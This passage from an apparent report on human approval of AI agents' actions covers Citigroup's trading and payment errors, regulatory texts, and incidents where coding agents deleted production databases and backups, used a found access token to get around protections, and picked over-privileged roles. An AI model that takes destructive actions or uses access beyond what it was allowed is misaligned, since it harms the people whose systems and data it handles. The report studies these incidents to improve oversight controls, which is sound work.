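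The lenders, unlike the approvers, saw the amount. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court later held that the transfer was unusual enough to alert them to a mistake. Recovering a payment can be very expensive even when it is recoverable in principle. The trial court had let the lenders keep the money, so Citigroup spent two years in court before it won.

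### The basket trade, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares (a group of orders sent together) worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, and created orders worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024) and Prudential Regulation Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024) fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

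The screens required confirmation of the order from the trader, not from a second person. The trader first checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A box then listed 711 warnings across 40 screenfuls, with only 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss with a single click. The warning about the size of the whole basket would have been the most useful, but market data was missing, so it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

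The last box was short. It gave the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The long list therefore can't be the whole explanation. By then the trader had already seen the expected figure once and dismissed one box, and may have treated the last box as a formality. A reviewer would be more likely to catch the error if one sentence showed both numbers, such as "You meant to sell $58 million; this will sell $196 billion." To display that, the software needs a record of the intended amount that doesn't come from the order itself.

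| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Approved in the last box | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Not suspended when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and the execution software was spreading the orders over the day, so the firm sold only $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. It lost $48 million. Several European share indices fell sharply during those minutes.

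A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented all of it. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had added it in London. Such a limit only stops extremely large orders, though, and a basket of $580 million, ten times what the trader wanted, would have passed.

The existing hard blocks also acted on one order at a time. They removed any order above $2 billion, at least 34 times the size of the entire intended basket, but let the others continue. If an agent submits a batch of payments and one exceeds a hard limit, the software should hold the whole batch until someone finds out why.

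Limits can also become too loose without anyone noticing. One control suspended trading in a share when its price moved more than 5% from where it had started. The firm raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident.

Two monitoring teams also missed the problem. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about oversized orders, although it was searching the news for the cause of the market's fall. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team didn't send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the error in a separate risk system, which showed a growing $800 million bet on falling prices instead of the expected bet of about $1.1 billion on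 rising prices.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes a smaller incident at the firm in May 2018 that more closely resembles the cumulative violations in agent logs. A client was moving its shares from another bank, so the firm had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections saw the purchase order, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. It didn't see the rejected sale order until the closing auction was over. The purchase went through without the sale and pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

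Resending the rejected order in smaller pieces was reasonable given what the desk could see. The monitoring tool listed alerts individually, without ranking them by size or linking the purchase to the sale, and the trader hadn't told the desk that the two belonged together. A one-line note that the purchase needed a matching sale would have given the desk a reason to wait.

### The $81 trillion credit, 2024

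In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The details come from *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), a Financial Times report based on an internal account and people familiar with the event. The bank confirmed an input error between two of its ledger accounts, but no regulator has published findings, so the evidence is weaker than for the other two cases.

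In mid-March, a sanctions filter wrongly stopped four payments to Brazil that totalled $280. Staff soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them, and a second official who checked the transaction also missed the error. The bank processed the transaction at the start of the next business day.

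A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted. The bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and its spokesperson told Lake that a payment of that size could not have been executed.

Either an empty amount field or a check against the original four payments would have prevented this particular mistake. The second official was checking the transaction, while the third found the mistake by seeing its effect on the bank's balances. The trader in 2022 also found the mistake in the resulting position, after approving it on the order screen. This is a reason for a company whose agent pays suppliers to calculate the effect of a payment before asking for approval and show it to the reviewer, for example as the account balance after the payment.

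The false alarm shows that a wrongful rejection can create risk as well as delay. Stopping a harmless payment moved it to an unfamiliar process with a badly designed screen, which made a much larger error possible. Companies should test the procedure for releasing a held payment as carefully as the one for holding it.

Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin. A near miss means that the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. These counts don't give a failure rate for checkers, because they don't include the number of payments checked or the errors that checkers stopped. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare Citigroup with its competitors.

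### A Terraform deletion, February 2026

Software engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, while Claude Code was cleaning up his cloud account. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. It records what it manages in a "state file", and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the file on the old one, so when Claude Code ran Terraform for a new website, Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and started building them again.

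Grigorev caught this first mistake when he saw a long list of new resources and knew that most of them should already exist. He stopped the agent, then told it to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over his old Terraform folder, which included the missing state file, so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems.

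The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them the same way would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

Grigorev had a chance to stop the deletion, but he had made it much less useful. By default, Terraform lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, he attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. He had to judge the agent's one-sentence description of its plan, which would have been sound if the state file had still contained only the duplicates.

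The same person caught one error and missed a worse one within about an hour. He caught the first after seeing a list that contradicted what he knew, but for the second he saw a plausible reason and no list. He would probably have stopped again if he had seen the production database on a list of planned deletions.

The case also shows that approval binding can fail if it covers too little. An approval tied only to the text `terraform destroy` would have stayed valid after the agent swapped the state file, even though the command would now delete different resources. The hash has to cover the state file or, better, the list of resources to be deleted. In logging terms, the deletion was a cumulative violation, and the decisive log entry recorded the unpacking of an archive.

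AWS found a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He blames himself, and says Claude had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. The deletion protection and backups would limit the damage even if he approved the wrong plan again.

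### PocketOS: a deletion without a pause, 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's production database and its attached backups with one call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

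Nobody approved the deletion because no step required approval. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which other software uses, deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says the agent found a long-lived access token on the computer's disk and used it to call that interface directly. Railway had built the interface for automated scripts, which are written on the assumption that commands run when sent.

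Crane blames Cursor, Railway and an industry that he believes advertises safety faster than it builds it. Railway puts more emphasis on how the agent got around existing protections. They agree on the mechanism, and in both accounts the agent had a credential that could delete the database.

Afterwards, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Those written rules hadn't worked as a pause point, and the confession is no better evidence of why the agent acted than any other summary an agent writes.

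Railway has since recovered the database and extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the interface. For this kind of action, the delay may be more useful than an approval prompt, because it protects the customer even if a person would have approved the deletion. The customer will normally notice a missing database well within two days. The delay wouldn't help with a payment or a leak of private data. A token that couldn't delete databases would have prevented the incident.

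### The disputed AWS outage, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters' summary, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes the cause in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, attributing the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions.

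The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can choose a destructive action and succeed because someone gave it too much access. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". Without the internal incident review, outsiders can't tell whether an engineer typing commands by hand would have made the same choice.

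The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something happened elsewhere in the company, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

The published accounts don't establish whether Kiro paused before deleting anything, which is the most important question for this topic. *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*, a Particle.news summary, reports that Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default. An engineer may have approved the deletion, approved a broader task that included it, or changed the default, or something else may have happened. The outage therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer failed or that a pause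 was missing.

As a remedy, Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, so a second engineer has to agree before anyone, with or without an agent, can make changes there. This applies the separation of maker and checker to access instead of to each action. It would prevent an agent from inheriting a single engineer's excessive permissions, but the second engineer won't necessarily see what the agent later does with its access.

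### Who should approve changes to software

Surveys of software teams provide some support for peer review but little for approval by people outside the team. DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, asked respondents which of four arrangements they used: approval of every production change by an external body such as a manager or change board, approval only for high-risk changes, peer review, or no approval process.

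*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports findings on how teams approve changes, drawing on more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better overall. Teams with external approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Approval only for high-risk changes, which is closest to the pause points discussed here, had no correlation with overall performance.

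DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal external approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Teams that required this approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group.

*Accelerate* counted recovery time as part of stability, but DORA now groups it with speed. Under the newer grouping, the 2018 result links external approval to slower work but shows no visible effect on stability. This is weaker than the common summary that external approval makes systems less stable.

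The surveys also can't show what caused what. An organisation with fragile systems or a recent disaster is more likely to set up a change board, which would make boards look worse than they are. Respondents described their own teams, and the researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts instead of drawing a random sample. The surveys in *Accelerate* also predate AI coding agents, and a board that meets weekly and knows little about the code differs from an engineer on duty who reviews one agent's plan.

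Still, the finding is a reason not to send an agent's database changes to a manager just because the manager is senior. A colleague on the shipping team would be a more useful reviewer for the shop's column deletion.

### Actions that were stopped

Detailed reports of successful stops are rare. Anthropic has described three such stops from its own use of Claude Code, and in all three its automatic checker, not a person, stopped the action.

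The largest case happened during a long session, when Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster of servers runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The checker flagged the commands before they ran. It isn't known whether a person would have caught them. An action on 2,000 pods looks alarming if the prompt shows the number, but a command can select pods by a short label, which might be all the reviewer sees.

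In the second case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The checker found the mismatch by comparing the role with the request. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this and asked the user what to do next. This case is a reason to look closely at whatever an agent tries after its first method fails. Grigorev's agent also changed methods, switching to `terraform destroy` after reporting that it couldn't finish the deletions another way.

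These examples confirm that the checker can stop serious actions in real work, but Anthropic selected them to promote it and does not list the dangerous actions it let through or the harmless ones it blocked. Anthropic also reports that the checker refused something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. It treats this as evidence that the checker is useful, though some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

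Citigroup's hard blocks are better documented because two regulators reconstructed what they did. The blocks removed $248 billion of orders from the basket while the trader was clicking through the warnings. Anthropic has added a comparable feature called "hard denies". The checker is designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is weaker than Citigroup's blocks, which a trader could not override. For an agent that makes payments, the stronger version is preferable, with a different person in charge of changing the limit.

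## What financial and infrastructure rules require

Official bodies now advise companies to have a person approve an AI agent's riskier actions, but little of this advice is binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it requires human oversight only for certain uses, which would not normally include the Northfield payment or the online shop's database change. Companies that use agents must still follow the general rules of their industry, such as the rules on trading controls under which British regulators fined Citigroup over its 2022 basket trade.

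### The Financial Stability Board's practices

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final list of 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the amount of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

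*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board's June consultation draft, presents its practices as options to choose from and sets higher expectations for large, complex firms than for small ones. The Board can't impose legal duties.

The draft's examples of possible approval triggers include high-risk actions, steps outside the scope that a person originally gave the agent, and payments above a certain value, which might need one or two approvals. A trigger based only on value could miss the Northfield payment, so a firm would also need a trigger for first payments to new accounts.

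The draft also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment. This prevents an agent from bypassing the approval step, but a person who retypes the payment can make a mistake, as in Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. A separate program that executes only approved payments avoids both problems.

The draft also addresses reviewers' effectiveness more directly than most official texts do. It defines meaningful oversight as oversight by people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft says firms should reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, assess whether reviewers are effective, and investigate those who always approve what the agent recommends. However, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. The draft recommends adversarial tests in which staff try to push an agent outside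 its limits, but its section on human oversight doesn't suggest planting bad requests to see whether reviewers catch them.

One of the draft's examples of how to prevent automation bias, showing a confidence score with the system's output, is doubtful because language models often overestimate their own accuracy. A high score could make a reviewer less careful about a bad action.

The draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. It also tells firms to look for "scope creep", such as an agent that queries more databases than its task requires. Looking for scope creep could have helped with the Northfield payment, because paying an invoice doesn't require changing a supplier's bank details. The change at entry 3 of the log should have stood out before anyone saw a request for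 approval.

### Why the Board dropped "synthetic employees"

In June the Board suggested that firms with many agents adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It removed this suggestion from the final text and instead advised firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

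A checker normally trusts an experienced colleague more than a new one, which is reasonable if the colleague will work tomorrow much as they did today. An agent that has prepared 5,000 correct payments may behave differently after someone connects it to a mailbox, so its record becomes weaker evidence that the next payment is sound. A firm should therefore review its rules for when an agent needs approval whenever it changes the agent's tools or instructions.

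Some controls designed for employees still make sense for AI agents. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend separating what an agent can technically access from what it has authority to do. PocketOS lost its database because its agent found a token that gave it access nobody had meant it to use. The lawyers also recommend backing written instructions with approval gates and restricted permissions, and regularly testing whether agents with significant authority defer to human approval.

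### Singapore's guidelines and the SAFR paper

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has been involved in two texts that are easy to confuse.

The first is its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026, which set out what MAS expects of every financial institution it supervises. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but it can count against an institution when MAS assesses its risks. Institutions should apply controls in proportion to their risk and review them regularly, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Human oversight is one of these controls.

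The guidelines take effect in two stages. From October 2027, institutions need an inventory of their AI uses and a way to assess the risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says the inventory should name the people accountable for each system, and the risk assessment should consider how much autonomy the system has. Simple policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Requirements for controls over the life of a system take effect on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Straits Times reports that human control is part of this second stage. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, so more specific expectations for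 approvals may come later.

The second text, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), deals directly with agents but has less official weight. MAS published it on 3 July 2026 together with financial institutions and technology companies. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework from BuildFin.ai, an MAS initiative. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and doesn't indicate what MAS will do next. A bank therefore can't cite SAFR as proof that it has met MAS's expectations.

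Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* lists the three matters SAFR addresses: how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person, and what to record for each decision. The checks happen before the action runs.

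Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* says these checks are needed because agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. This is a good argument against relying on someone to watch an agent and try to stop it, but a weaker one against pause points, where the agent has to wait however fast it works. Pause points are limited by how many requests a person can read properly in a day.

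### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it defines by their purpose. In finance, these include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy and systems that assess risk or set prices for a person's life or health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that pays company invoices does none of these things.

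The infrastructure category covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud data centres. It excludes components used only for cyber-security. Kiro, the coding agent in the disputed AWS outage, would probably fall outside the category too, because its job was to change software, not to protect people or equipment. The Act therefore leaves out many of the infrastructure changes that companies now use agents to make.

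For systems that are covered, the Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
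- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions do not generally require approval in advance. A lender could let a system decide on loans and have an employee reverse the bad decisions, as long as the employee can do so effectively. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the log must identify them.

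The duty to raise awareness of automation bias is modest, because awareness doesn't remove the bias. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers often missed faults even after an explicit warning. A bank could give its loan officers an hour of training on automation bias without knowing whether their decisions had improved.

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. For infrastructure, six months may be too short, because a bad change can go unnoticed until the component it affected is needed in an emergency.

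The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with its requirements, which include effective oversight. But it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require the tests to involve reviewers, so a provider could test that the "stop" button works without testing whether reviewers would know when to press it.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the credit, insurance and infrastructure uses described here. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

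### Operational technology

In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which offers advice to operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals.

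The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety, and that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings. They recommend involving people in important decisions and having failsafes that keep the plant operating safely if the AI fails. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

That last warning applies to approvals. An engineer who approves an agent's request to open a valve needs to know what the pressure should be, and may lose that knowledge after years of approving requests instead of operating valves. A second sensor or a mechanical relief valve gives protection that doesn't depend on the engineer's judgement.

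Singapore's IMDA has also extended its guidance to physical systems, though this guidance isn't binding either. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that version 1.5 of the IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026, covers access controls, monitoring and human approval for agents in warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces.

### The texts side by side

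| Text and status | When must a person approve? | What must that person get? | What must the company record? | Must anyone test that approval works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board practices: **advice** | When a trigger set by the firm applies; the draft suggests high-risk actions and large payments | In the draft: the means to assess the output, authority to intervene, and training | In the draft: reasoning, tools and data used, and outcome | The draft advises firms to assess reviewers and look for rubber-stamping |
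| MAS guidelines: **supervisory expectations**, from October 2027 | The institution decides, in proportion to risk | The institution decides, in proportion to risk | An inventory of AI uses and the people accountable | Institutions should review their controls regularly |
| SAFR: **industry proposal** | No requirement; it proposes triggers for human review | No requirement | No requirement; it proposes a record of each decision | No requirement |
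| EU AI Act: **binding**, mostly from December 2027 | No general rule for credit or infrastructure; two people for remote biometric identification | An understanding of the system, and the power to override and stop it | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Providers must test for compliance, but the Act sets no catch rate for reviewers |
| Operational-technology principles: **advice** | Important decisions, especially on safety | Training, and the skills to run the plant without AI | Left largely to the operator | Operators should test the AI system and its failsafes |

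The largest gap is in the third column. These texts cover the reviewer's training and powers more fully than what the reviewer should see on the screen. A bank could follow them and still show its reviewer only a payee, an amount and an "approve" button. Yet the Ledger experiment suggests that people make better decisions when they can see the instruction and the history.

### Is accountability reason enough?

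Rules like these depend on reviewers being able to spot bad requests, but people in the experiments approved many of the bad requests they saw. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests more intensive human oversight as a temporary remedy when an AI system performs poorly. Reviewers would then have more requests to read, and more of them would be bad. This remedy works only if the firm has spare reviewers who can find the bad requests.

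The Board recognises part of the problem in its draft, which says that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, but that firms and individuals remain accountable even then. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale.

Accountability is the main reply to the objection. An approval identifies someone who had authority over the action and gives an auditor a place to start if something goes wrong. It can also help the company defend itself. Chandrasekhar and colleagues point out that a company keeps its legal obligations when it hands work to an AI system, and that it can use good controls to show it governed responsibly if an agent misbehaves. Pan also accepts accountability as a reason to keep a checkpoint, and adds in The Business Times that the bank should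 be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't always justify a pause. A company can make someone accountable for an agent without asking them to approve each payment. MAS's inventory does this by naming the people responsible for each system, and an auditor can use the log to examine payments afterwards. Approving an individual payment is still useful when a law or contract requires a person's consent to it, or when the company wants any theft to require the cooperation of two people.

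It is also unfair to hold reviewers accountable for what they could not see. Suppose a clerk approves 400 payments a day from a screen that shows only names and amounts, and one payment goes to a thief. The clerk's name is on the record, but the manager who chose the screen and the daily target had far more control over the outcome. If the company blames the clerk and changes nothing else, the next clerk will probably make the same mistake.

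An approval record kept for accountability should therefore include what the reviewer saw and how long they had to decide. Under the draft's section on human oversight, firms should keep a detailed record of what the agent did, but they don't have to keep a copy of the approval screen. Without it, an auditor could find out who approved the Northfield payment, but not whether that person could have known that the account number came from an email.
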